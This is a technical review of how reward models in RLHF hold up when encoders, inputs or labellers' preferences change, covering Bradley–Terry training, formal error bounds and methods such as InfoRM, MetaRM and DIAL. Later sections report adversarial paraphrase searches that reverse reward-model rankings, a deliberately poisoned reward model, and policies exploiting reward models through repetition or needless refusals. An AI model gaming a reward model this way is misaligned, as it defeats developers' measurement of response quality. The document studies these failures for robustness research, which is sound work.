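# Robustness of learned preference models to changes in the encoder and in labellers' preferences

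## Reward models, encoders and the ways their conditions can change

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Its developers train it on human judgements so that responses people prefer receive higher rewards. They then use it to train and evaluate language models, mainly for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a poem is good. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

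A reward model's score depends on an encoder, the part of the network that turns text into numerical features, and on the preferences of the people who supplied the judgements. After training, developers can replace the underlying language model with a newer one, and people's preferences can change. The best-known mathematical guarantees for reward models assume that neither happens.

### From comparisons to a score

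Training a reward model starts with a labeller reading a prompt and two responses, then marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several versions of this task, including a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the answer to one chosen and one rejected response before training. The chosen response doesn't have to be correct, only preferred to the other, so two wrong answers can still make a useful comparison.

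The encoder is usually a pretrained language model without its last layer. It reads the prompt x and the response y together and produces a feature vector φ(x, y), normally the network's internal state at the final token of the text. On top sits the reward head, a single layer with weights θ. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Labellers supply choices and never scores, so something has to connect the two. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength and sets the probability that item i beats item j at the strength of i divided by the sum of both strengths. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its reward, the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B becomes

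P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 7 and 6 describe the same preference as scores of 107 and 106.

Training looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. For each comparison the loss is

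L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose B. With a fixed encoder, each comparison moves the weights along the difference between the two feature vectors, φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected), and the step is larger when the model gave the labeller's choice a lower probability. The comparison therefore doesn't change the weight of a feature that has the same value for both responses.

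If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent their preferences, because no three scores fit all three comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limitation. A pairwise preference model avoids it by taking both responses as input and predicting which one people prefer, without scoring each separately.

### What developers do with the scores

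In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The penalty is used partly because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data.

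In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy, and only the order of the scores matters. In reinforcement learning, the size of the scores also matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL penalty coefficient β, which lets the policy drift further from the reference model.

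Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the policy that maximises the penalised objective for a given reward, and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and Z(x) a normalising term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only the two language models:

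L = −log σ(β log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

Developers can minimise the DPO loss directly on the stored comparisons. With β = 0.5, a reward difference of 1 between A and B means that the policy's odds of writing A rather than B are e², or about 7.4, times the reference model's. DPO removes a network and a training stage but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so a change in what labellers prefer affects it too.

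### A reward model with two features

Real feature vectors are long and their entries have no names, so a toy model with two named features makes the arithmetic easier to follow. In this model, the encoder outputs a response's accuracy and length, in that order and each in arbitrary units. The labellers' true weights are θ = (2, 1), meaning that they like longer answers but care twice as much about accuracy as about length.

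Response A is accurate and short, with features (3, 1). Response B is less accurate and longer, with features (2, 2). The reward of A is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and that of B is 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6. The difference is 1, so labellers choose A about 73% of the time.

### What can change after training

Let θ_t stand for the weights that describe the labellers' preferences at time t. The true reward at that time is

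r_t(x, y) = θ_t · φ(x, y)

This assumes that the features contain whatever the labellers care about. Even under that assumption, the prompts and responses (x, y), the encoder φ and the weights θ_t can all change.

**Input shift**, known more generally in machine learning as covariate shift, is a change in the prompts and responses that the model scores, while the encoder and the labellers' preferences stay the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the program was trained only on photographs. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses a stricter term, pure covariate drift, for cases where the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input does not.

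In the toy model, suppose that every training comparison looked like A against B, with one unit of accuracy traded for one unit of length. Training could then produce the weights (3, 2) instead of (2, 1), because both give A a lead of exactly 1 and so predict the training labels equally well. Users then start sending prompts that draw much longer answers. Response C has features (5, 1) and response D has (2, 6). Under the true weights C scores 11 and D scores 10, so labellers would choose C with probability 0.73. Under the learned weights C scores 17 and D scores 18, so the model puts that probability at 0.27 and ranks the pair the wrong way round.

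**Representation shift** is a change in the feature vector that the encoder gives to the same prompt and response. Something similar can happen in photo software. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* that an upgrade can disable search until the program has re-indexed the whole collection. The pictures have not changed, but their new features do not match the stored ones.

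Suppose a new encoder outputs length first and accuracy second. Response A now has the vector (1, 3), and B still has (2, 2). The old head, with weights (2, 1), gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 6. The predicted probability for A falls from 0.73 to 0.27, although the texts and the labellers' preferences are the same. This encoder has lost no information, so a new head with weights (1, 2) would restore every score. With thousands of unnamed features, the mismatch is much harder to see. If the new encoder outputs a different number of features, the old head cannot be applied.

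**Label non-stationarity** is a change over time in the probability that the same comparison receives a given label. For example, if shoppers compare the same wide and narrow trousers ten years apart, the majority preference may change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists new information, a change in who answers and cultural trends among the possible causes. Lambert adds that judging many examples in a row may change a labeller's preferences.

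In the toy model, let θ_t move from (2, 1) to (1, 2) as labellers come to want more detail. The true rewards of A and B are now 5 and 6, so labellers choose A with probability 0.27, while a model trained on the earlier labels still predicts 0.73.

Swapping the features and swapping the weights create the same mismatch between model and labellers, but they need different repairs. If the encoder has changed, the old labels are still correct, and a developer can run the old comparisons through the new encoder and fit a new head. If the labellers' preferences have changed, a new head fitted to the old comparisons would only reproduce the old preferences, so the developer needs recent labels. In the case of the long answers C and D, the old labels are correct but don't provide enough information, so the developer needs labels on comparisons of the new kind.

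The standard vocabulary does not separate these cases cleanly. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which includes both input shift and label non-stationarity. Representation shift fits these categories badly because, if the feature vector counts as the input, swapping the encoder changes both which vectors occur and which labels go with a given vector, even though the texts and the labellers are unchanged.

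### Label noise and lasting disagreement

Labels for the same comparison can also vary while the underlying preference stays constant, which is called label noise. Someone who tastes two similar coffees may pick one today and the other tomorrow without any change of taste. The Bradley–Terry model includes this noise. When two responses differ in reward by 1, the model gives the lower-scoring one about a 27% chance of being chosen.

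Lasting disagreement is a stable difference between people, as when one office colleague always wants the window open and another always wants it shut. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% dissatisfied every time. If it gives each answer as often as people prefer it, everyone is dissatisfied about half the time. The paper describes each person by their own weights on shared features, and the toy model can do the same. If half the labellers have weights (2, 1) and the other half (1, 2), the two halves choose A with probability 0.73 and 0.27 respectively, and the pooled labels split evenly.

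An even split between A and B is therefore ambiguous. It can come from labellers who are indifferent, from two camps with opposite preferences, or from a single group whose weights changed from (2, 1) to (1, 2) halfway through data collection. Labeller identifiers can reveal the camps, and dates can reveal the change. If a dataset records neither, the split looks like noise to the developer. Son and colleagues point out that methods that don't account for changes over time treat preference change as label noise.

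Disagreement between labellers can also cause label non-stationarity when the makeup of the labelling team changes. If the camp with weights (2, 1) shrinks from half of the team to a quarter, the pooled probability of choosing A falls from 0.50 to 0.38, even though no individual has changed their mind. A reward model trained on the earlier pool is then out of date.

### The promises in question

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the linear form above and assume that φ is known and fixed and that all the labels come from one true θ. They prove that the error in the learned weights, measured along the feature differences in the data, shrinks as comparisons accumulate. They also prove that pessimism, which scores each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data, yields a policy close to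 the best one when coverage is adequate. They acknowledge in a footnote that the encoder of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model they use as an example, can also change during reward training, and that they hold it fixed to simplify the analysis.

So the assumption that the encoder is fixed can fail even before deployment, and the assumption that labellers' preferences are constant becomes harder to defend the longer a developer collects labels. Which guarantees about a reward model still hold when its inputs, its encoder or its labellers' preferences change?

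## The guarantee for a fixed encoder and constant labellers

Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the weights that a developer learns from n comparisons can be from the labellers' true weights. The error depends on which comparisons the labellers saw as well as how many. A developer can't learn how much labellers care about accuracy from a thousand pairs of answers that differ only in length. The theorem therefore uses a measure of error in which features count more if they varied more in the training comparisons.

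### How large the error in the weights can be

Let z_i be the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison i, that is, φ(x_i, A_i) − φ(x_i, B_i). The covariance matrix of the feature differences is

Σ = (z_1 z_1ᵀ + … + z_n z_nᵀ) / n

In the toy model this is a table with two rows and two columns. The mean squared difference in accuracy and the mean squared difference in length stand on the diagonal, and the other two entries show whether the differences tend to go together. The Σ-norm of a vector v is

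‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀ Σ v)

which equals the root mean square of v · z_i over the training comparisons. If v is the error in the weights, then v · z_i is the error in the predicted reward difference for comparison i. A small Σ-norm means that the model gets the reward differences in its own training data nearly right.

Write θ̂ for the maximum-likelihood weights, the ones that make the observed choices most probable, and d for the number of features. If the training comparisons vary in every feature direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

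‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n))

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The number of features affects the bound much more than the failure probability δ does. With 4,096 features and δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is only about 3. The theorem gives the rate at which the error shrinks, but a developer can't use it to work out how many labels to buy because the constant C is unspecified.

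The factor γ reflects how informative a label is. When one response is far better than the other, nearly everyone picks it, and the label hardly shows whether the difference in reward is 5 or 6. If no feature vector is longer than L and no weight vector is longer than B, every reward lies between −LB and LB, and

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB))

The lemma is printed with LB, but its proof gives 2LB, which is correct because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB. When LB rises from 1 to 5, 1/γ² grows from about 91 to about 485 million, so reaching the same bound takes roughly five million times as many comparisons. This is a worst case, since few real pairs have rewards at opposite extremes.

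### Errors in poorly covered directions

Suppose that the feature differences in the training data have a mean square of 0.01 in accuracy and 1 in length, and that the two are uncorrelated. For an error of a in the accuracy weight and b in the length weight,

‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ = √(0.01 a² + b²)

If the theorem limits this to 0.05, the length weight can be wrong by at most 0.05, but the accuracy weight can be wrong by 0.5. The learned weights could then be (1.5, 1) instead of (2, 1).

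This mistake barely affects predictions on the training pairs. They typically differ by 0.1 in accuracy, so the predicted reward difference is off by about 0.05 and the predicted probability by about one percentage point. A test set of similar pairs would not reveal the mistake either. But the long answers C and D from the previous section, with features (5, 1) and (2, 6), differ by 3 in accuracy. Their true rewards are 11 and 10, but the learned weights give them 8.5 and 9, so the model wrongly prefers D.

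In the earlier version of that example, the learned weights were (3, 2), so the error was (1, 1), and every feature difference was (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The inner product of the error with each difference is zero, so the Σ-norm of the error is also zero, and more comparisons of that kind would not correct the error.

When the comparisons leave out a direction entirely, Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues handle this by adding a small number λ to each diagonal entry of Σ and a term λB² under the square root. With the λ they suggest, the error bound in an uncovered direction is a constant times B, the limit the theorem already placed on the weights, so the data add nothing in that direction.

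Zhu and colleagues suggest that a developer who can still collect labels should choose pairs whose feature difference is poorly covered by past comparisons. In the toy model, this means asking labellers to compare answers that differ in accuracy. Raising the mean squared difference in accuracy from 0.01 to 0.25 would cut the possible error in the accuracy weight from 0.5 to 0.1.

### How the proof works

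The learned weights minimise the loss, so their loss is no higher than that of the true weights. If the loss rises steeply away from the true weights, the learned weights must be close to them. Zhu and colleagues therefore need to show that the loss curves upwards strongly enough, and that chance variation in the labels gives it only a small slope at the true weights.

For one comparison, the curvature of the loss is p(1 − p) z_i z_iᵀ, where p is the predicted probability that the labeller chooses A. With bounded rewards, p(1 − p) is at least γ, so the average curvature is at least γΣ. This calculation requires the reward to be linear in θ and the feature differences z_i to stay fixed as θ varies. If training also changes φ, the curvature gains another term, which can be negative, and the loss may have more than one local minimum.

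The gradient of the loss at the true weights is the average of (p_i − label_i) z_i, where label_i is 1 if the labeller chose A and 0 otherwise. For the toy responses A and B, p is 0.73, so p − label is −0.27 when the labeller chooses A and 0.73 when the labeller chooses B. These happen 73% and 27% of the time, so p − label averages to zero.

They cancel only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the same θ produced all the labels. Suppose the labellers' weights change from (2, 1) to (1, 2) halfway through data collection. At the old weights, the bracket averages zero over the first half of the labels, but 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 over the second half. Collecting more labels after the change doesn't reduce the second average.

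Labels with the right average can still give inaccurate weights if their errors are correlated. The proof therefore assumes that the labels are independent, and applies a standard inequality for sums of independent variables to show that the tilt is of order √((d + log(1/δ)) / n). Dividing the tilt by the curvature γ gives the bound on the weights.

Independence affects how a developer should count labels. The labellers for InstructGPT ranked several responses to a prompt at once, and its developers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, which are not 36 independent judgements. Zhu and colleagues extend the theorem to this procedure, with n as the number of rankings rather than pairs. In their simulations with four and nine responses per ranking, fitting each ranking as a whole gave a smaller error than splitting it into pairs, and the advantage was larger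 with nine responses.

### From learned weights to a good policy

Developers care about the responses that a policy produces, so Zhu and colleagues define the policy's loss as the average true reward of the best available response minus that of the response the policy chooses. They construct an example in which the obvious policy, which picks the response that scores highest under θ̂, keeps failing however many labels there are.

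The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and there are four possible responses.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| R2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| R3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| R4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Labellers compare R1 with R2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and R2 with R3 once. R2 is worse than R3 by one point, but a labeller still chooses it with probability 0.27. This single label is the only evidence about the weight of the first feature, so if the labeller chooses R2, maximum likelihood makes the weight positive. R1 or R2 then looks best, and the policy loses at least 1 compared with R4. The proof multiplies a probability of 0.26 for the misleading label by 0.5, an allowance for unlucky labels on the other pair, and gets an expected loss of 0.13. The theorem states a loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The proof covers only n above 500, although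 the chance of the misleading label is the same for any n.

The example deliberately assigns every additional label to a pair that can't show whether R2 is worse than R3. A developer who used a fixed share of the labels to compare R2 with R3 would soon learn that R2 is worse. So the theorem shows that a large number of labels is not enough by itself, not that maximum likelihood usually fails.

Pessimism repairs the failure. Zhu and colleagues collect all the weight vectors within a Σ-norm distance f of θ̂, where f is the error bound above. For each policy they compute the lowest average reward that any of these weight vectors gives, and they choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest. With a linear reward the minimum has an exact formula:

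lowest value = θ̂ · (φ̄ − v) − f √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄ − v))

Here φ̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses. The square root is the coverage term, which is large when φ̄ differs from v in directions where the training comparisons varied little. The reference vector v is the same for every policy and is often set to the most common feature vector in the data. Without v, the coverage term would heavily penalise a feature that all responses share, because no comparison varies in it, even though such a feature can't affect which response is best.

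In the toy model with mean squares of 0.01 and 1, f = 0.05 and v = (2, 2), suppose the learned weights are (2.5, 1), which overrate accuracy. Response E has features (6, 2) and response F has (2, 11). Relative to v, their true rewards are 8 and 9, but the learned weights give 10 and 9, so the plain policy picks E. The penalty is 0.5 for each unit of accuracy and 0.05 for each unit of length away from v. This lowers E to 8 and F to 8.55, so the pessimistic policy correctly picks F.

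This caution can make the policy choose a worse response. Suppose the learned weights are exactly right and the alternative to E is response G, with features (2, 9). The true values of E and G are 8 and 7, but their pessimistic values are 6 and 6.65, so the policy picks G.

Zhu and colleagues bound such losses. If the true weights are among those within distance f, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, the lowest value of a policy never exceeds its true value. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the lowest value of the best policy, and that falls short of the best policy's true value by at most

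2f √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄ − v))

where φ̄ now belongs to the best policy. The data need to cover the responses of the best policy, but they don't need to cover all the bad ones. If they cover the best policy poorly, the same argument works for any other policy as the standard of comparison.

In the example with four responses, no labeller judged R4. But R4 differs from R3 only in the second feature, and labellers compared R1 and R2, which also differ only in that feature, n − 1 times. The penalty on R4 therefore shrinks as labels accumulate, while the penalty on R1 and R2 stays large because a single comparison covers the first feature. The loss of the pessimistic policy falls at a rate of 1/√n. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, the maximum-likelihood weights converged in the Σ-norm but still gave a poor policy, while the loss of the pessimistic policy also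 went towards zero. The pessimistic policy can achieve this only because the encoder's features connect R4 to the responses that labellers judged.

No other method can do much better in general. Zhu and colleagues show that if Λ is an upper limit on the best policy's coverage term, every method has a loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem within that limit.

### What the guarantee depends on

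The two proofs rest on five premises, apart from the limits on the size of features and weights.

| Premise | Where the proofs rely on it | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is linear in the features, and the Bradley–Terry model is correct | Curvature of the loss; label errors that cancel on average | Labellers care about something that the encoder leaves out |
| φ is fixed | The same φ appears in the label probabilities, in Σ and in φ̄ | A developer replaces the language model beneath the reward head |
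| One θ describes all labels | Label errors that cancel on average | Labellers' preferences change during data collection |
| Labels are independent | Size of the tilt at the true weights | Labellers copy one another's answers |
| The comparisons cover the best policy | Bound on the policy's loss | Training pairs hardly differ in accuracy |

If users start sending different prompts, φ̄ changes and the coverage term may grow. The proof still holds as long as the developer computes φ̄ on the new prompts, but the bound can become too loose to be useful. If φ or θ changes, however, the true weights may no longer lie within distance f of θ̂, and the lowest value can then exceed the true value.

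Zhu and colleagues discuss the premise that φ is fixed in their conclusion as well as in the footnote on InstructGPT. They write that in practical fine-tuning φ "is not fixed but may change slowly", and they leave open how to construct a valid confidence bound for that case. They also note that developers normally use the reward to fine-tune an existing policy, whereas the theorem concerns a policy that picks the response with the best value.

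### Neural reward models without a limit on their scores

Developers usually train the encoder and the head together, and nothing in a standard network limits the size of its scores, which makes the pessimistic estimator hard to use directly. Without a limit on the rewards, γ can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the error bound becomes infinite. A flexible network may also fit every training comparison while giving an unfamiliar response any score at all. The lowest score consistent with the data is then minus infinity for every such response, so it can't be used to choose between them.

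A developer could force the scores into a fixed range. Zhu and colleagues analyse non-linear rewards under limits on their size, gradient and second derivative. The gradient of the reward with respect to the parameters replaces φ. But the bound gains a term that grows with the limit on the second derivative and doesn't shrink as n increases, so even unlimited data would not guarantee the right parameters. They leave removing this term as an open problem.

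Computation is also a difficulty, because the formula for the lowest value depends on the reward being linear. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They point to approximations from offline reinforcement learning and to the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point, which they regard their analysis as justifying. The justification is loose, since the usual KL penalty does not depend on which feature directions the comparisons covered.

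Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a penalty that is closer to the formula. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers, and its training objective favours information that predicts preferences over everything else. During reinforcement learning they subtract a penalty for responses whose vectors lie far from those of the language model before reinforcement learning. If h is the vector of a response, μ the average vector of the earlier model's responses and S their covariance matrix, the distance is

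√((h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ))

This has the same form as the coverage term, with μ in place of v. To connect the two, Miao and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in features from "a fixed encoder", that both responses in each comparison are sampled independently from the earlier model, and that the features have mean zero. The covariance of the feature differences is then about twice that of the features, so distance from the earlier model's responses can serve as a proxy for poor coverage.

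They describe the penalty as equivalent to pessimism, which is too strong. Their derivation takes the lowest reward for each response and then averages, while the pessimistic objective averages first and then takes the lowest value. The first method can give a lower figure, so their rule is more cautious. Two answers to the same prompt also tend to share features, which makes the assumption of independence less plausible.

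InfoRM doesn't meet the premises either. Miao and colleagues train its encoder on the preference data and put a small neural network on top instead of a linear head. The encoder is fixed once reinforcement learning begins, so the distance is well defined at that stage. But the derivation starts from a bound on the error in the weights learned during reward training, when the encoder was still changing.

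The penalty nevertheless seems useful in practice. With the language model Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the policy trained with the penalty to those of the policy trained on InfoRM alone in 39.2% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts, and rated them worse in 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts the gap was small, 28.2% against 24.2%. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 flagged as exploiting the reward model, for example through repetition or needless refusals, lay far from the earlier model's responses in InfoRM's features. Miao and colleagues did not observe this pattern in the features of a standard reward model. The encoder therefore affects how unfamiliar a response looks and how much pessimism lowers its score.

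### A later theory with weaker coverage

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) object that earlier analyses assume too much coverage and treat policy training as perfect maximisation. They study how well a policy trained on n prompts performs on new ones. Their main tool is algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained policy's objective value changes if one training prompt is swapped for another. If the change is small, the policy can't have adapted too closely to particular prompts.

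Their coverage condition requires only that the part of the feature vectors outside what the training prompts cover shrinks as prompts accumulate, which is weaker than requiring variation in every direction. Under this condition, the gap between the trained policy and the best one is of order 1/√n for n prompts, apart from logarithmic factors. Training by gradient ascent for T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/4), and stochastic gradient ascent, which uses random samples of the data, adds one of order T^(−1/8). With 10,000 prompts, and ignoring constants, gradient ascent would need about 100 million steps to bring the added term down to 1/√n, and the stochastic version would need 10^16. The bounds for these algorithms are therefore far too loose to predict the outcome of a real training run.

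Li and colleagues keep the linear reward, a single true θ and a "fixed feature mapping" φ. The mapping also enters the policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(θ · φ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A change in φ would therefore alter both the reward and the set of policies that training can reach. They assume that the true reward of every response is available, so their analysis uses no labels.

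## Changes in prompts and responses, and methods that correct for them

Input shift is the best-studied way for a reward model to become unreliable after training. Users may send new kinds of prompts, or the policy may write responses unlike those that labellers compared. Reinforcement learning almost inevitably produces such responses, because it moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including responses it overrates.

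### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they set aside before training. These come from the same sources as the training data, so each kind of prompt and response appears in roughly the same proportion. Suppose that a reward model ranks 95% of ordinary pairs correctly but does no better than chance on legal ones. If 2% of the test comparisons concern law, its accuracy on the test set is 94.1%. If a law firm uses the reward model and 40% of the prompts concern law, accuracy drops to 77%. A larger test set from the original sources would only make the 94.1% estimate more precise.

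In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for a warning sign that doesn't require labels. They took 1,000 prompts, sampled two responses to each from the policy, and recorded the difference in reward. The variance of these differences fell during reinforcement learning, which they interpret as the reward model losing its ability to tell responses apart. But the variance could also fall because the policy has settled into one style, since even a perfect reward model would give similar responses similar scores. Distinguishing between these explanations requires labels on the new responses.

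### Measurements on altered text

Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) at Scale AI made an early measurement of these effects in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested one reward model, built on the encoder DeBERTa, on human comparisons between summaries. They randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the prompts, the responses or both, and raised the probability of a change to create larger shifts. Accuracy fell in all cases, and it fell more when they altered responses than when they altered prompts. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers had expected. The model may therefore have scored many summaries on how they read, making little use of the text being summarised.

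They also measured calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 73% of the pairs for which its confidence is 73%. When the responses changed slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the model became overconfident. When the responses changed a lot, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. Better calibration doesn't necessarily make the model useful, because a model that gives each of two nonsense answers a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose between them. Random changes can also alter which response is better, so the original labels become less reliable as the shift grows.

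Pikus and colleagues suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs with the energy score, −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which is high when both rewards are low. It detected altered responses more easily than altered prompts. However, adding 100 to both rewards lowers the energy by 100 without changing the predicted preference, so the score can differ between two prompts for reasons unrelated to input shift.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) transformed inputs in ways that preserve their meaning, or at least the correct ranking. The accuracy of leading reward models dropped substantially and sometimes fell well below 50%. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right, so accuracy well below 50% means that the transformation made the model systematically favour the worse response.

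The same researchers then trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases. This roughly halved the drop in accuracy on the hard chat comparisons in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. The training also helped against other kinds of transformation, which suggests that the models had learned more than to recognise paraphrases. When used for alignment, the robust reward model led to outputs that won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with a standard one.

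*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a project at ETH Zürich, searches for rewrites that make a reward model reverse its ranking of two responses. An algorithm finds the five tokens in each response that most affect the reward, and GPT-4o rephrases the text at those points without changing its meaning. These steps repeat until the ranking reverses, for at most 15 rounds. In another test, the researchers append a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. The table gives the results on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The last two columns count only pairs that the model had ranked correctly.

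| Reward model | Correct before the change | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

These figures show how often a search can find a reversal, and ordinary paraphrases would cause reversals much less often. The results for Beaver are hard to interpret because its initial accuracy was close to chance. The added sentences are weaker evidence than the paraphrases, since a labeller could reasonably mark down an answer that ends with a statement that it is misleading. On a second dataset, TruthfulQA, paraphrases reversed 60% to 64% of the correct rankings in the three models that had not been deliberately corrupted. But before the paraphrasing, those models agreed with the dataset's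 labels on at most 28.4% of the pairs.

The encoder stays the same in these tests, so any change in the score comes from the new wording. To see how the change appears inside the network, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a hidden state into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. For the Llama-based model, a classifier using these features identified reversed paraphrase pairs with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% using the raw hidden states. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier had partly learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's paraphrases.

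Correcting the scores was harder. A learned correction restored the right ranking in 81.3% of the pairs reversed by added sentences but only 20.5% of those reversed by paraphrase. It also reversed about 4% to 6% of the rankings on unaltered pairs.

### Adapting to new responses without new labels

A developer can ask labellers to compare the new responses, but this takes time and money at every stage of training. MetaRM and a later method called DIAL use the new responses without having them labelled.

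MetaRM assumes that a good reward model should give clearly different scores to different responses. For k responses s_1, …, s_k to the same prompt, Dou and colleagues define

J = (2/k²) Σ σ(|r(x, s_i) − r(x, s_j)|), summed over all pairs i < j

Write ω for all the parameters of the reward model, including the encoder, and L for the Bradley–Terry loss on the old comparisons. Each training step has four parts:

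1. Sample responses from the current policy and compute J.
2. Move the parameters temporarily in the direction that increases J, which gives ω′ = ω + η∇J(ω).
3. Compute the gradient of L at ω′.
4. Use this gradient to update the original parameters, so that the new ω is ω − α∇L(ω′).

Dou and colleagues interpret the procedure as learning more from the old comparisons that also help to separate the new responses. They alternated it with reinforcement learning for several rounds, using Llama 2 7B, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policy with the model before reinforcement learning. On harmlessness prompts, the policy's win rate rose from 44% after the first round to 69% after the third, while its losses fell from 12% to 3%. The win rate then fell to 64% in the fourth round. On summaries, it rose from 51% to 78% over four rounds and then fell to 72%. Against ordinary RLHF, MetaRM won 54%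 and lost 15% of the harmlessness comparisons, but Dou and colleagues chose MetaRM's best round for this comparison, which favours their method.

J rewards a difference in scores regardless of which response scores higher. In the toy model, the long answer C should score one point above D, but the weights (3, 2) put it one point below. J is 0.37 in both cases, so it can't be used to detect that the order is wrong. Information about which response is better still comes only from the old comparisons.

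If a developer trains only the head on a fixed encoder, MetaRM can't correct this error. Whatever happened in step 2, the gradient in step 4 still points along the old feature differences, which don't reveal the error. The full method also changes the encoder, so it may do better, but its objective doesn't ensure that the new scores have the right order.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that trains the encoder to represent texts from two domains alike. It needs labelled comparisons from a source domain, such as English, and unlabelled texts from a target domain, such as Korean. The encoder has two heads, a reward head and a critic. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the source and target feature vectors, which is the least average distance that one set of points must move to match the other. The encoder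 learns to reduce this distance and, together with the reward head, to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on the source comparisons.

Wu and Choudhury tested this with Gemma 2B on Reddit answers that they had machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. For legal advice in Korean, it rose from 60% to 68%, close to the 69% of a model trained on labelled Korean comparisons. The translated pairs kept the labels of the English originals, so the experiment didn't test a change in labellers' preferences.

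For models trained on fragments of student arguments and tested on whole essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556. A rival method that regularises the encoder's hidden states reached 0.562, and a model trained on labelled essays reached 0.855. Adapting to unlabelled texts recovered most of the benefit of labels for the Korean legal answers but little of it for the essays.

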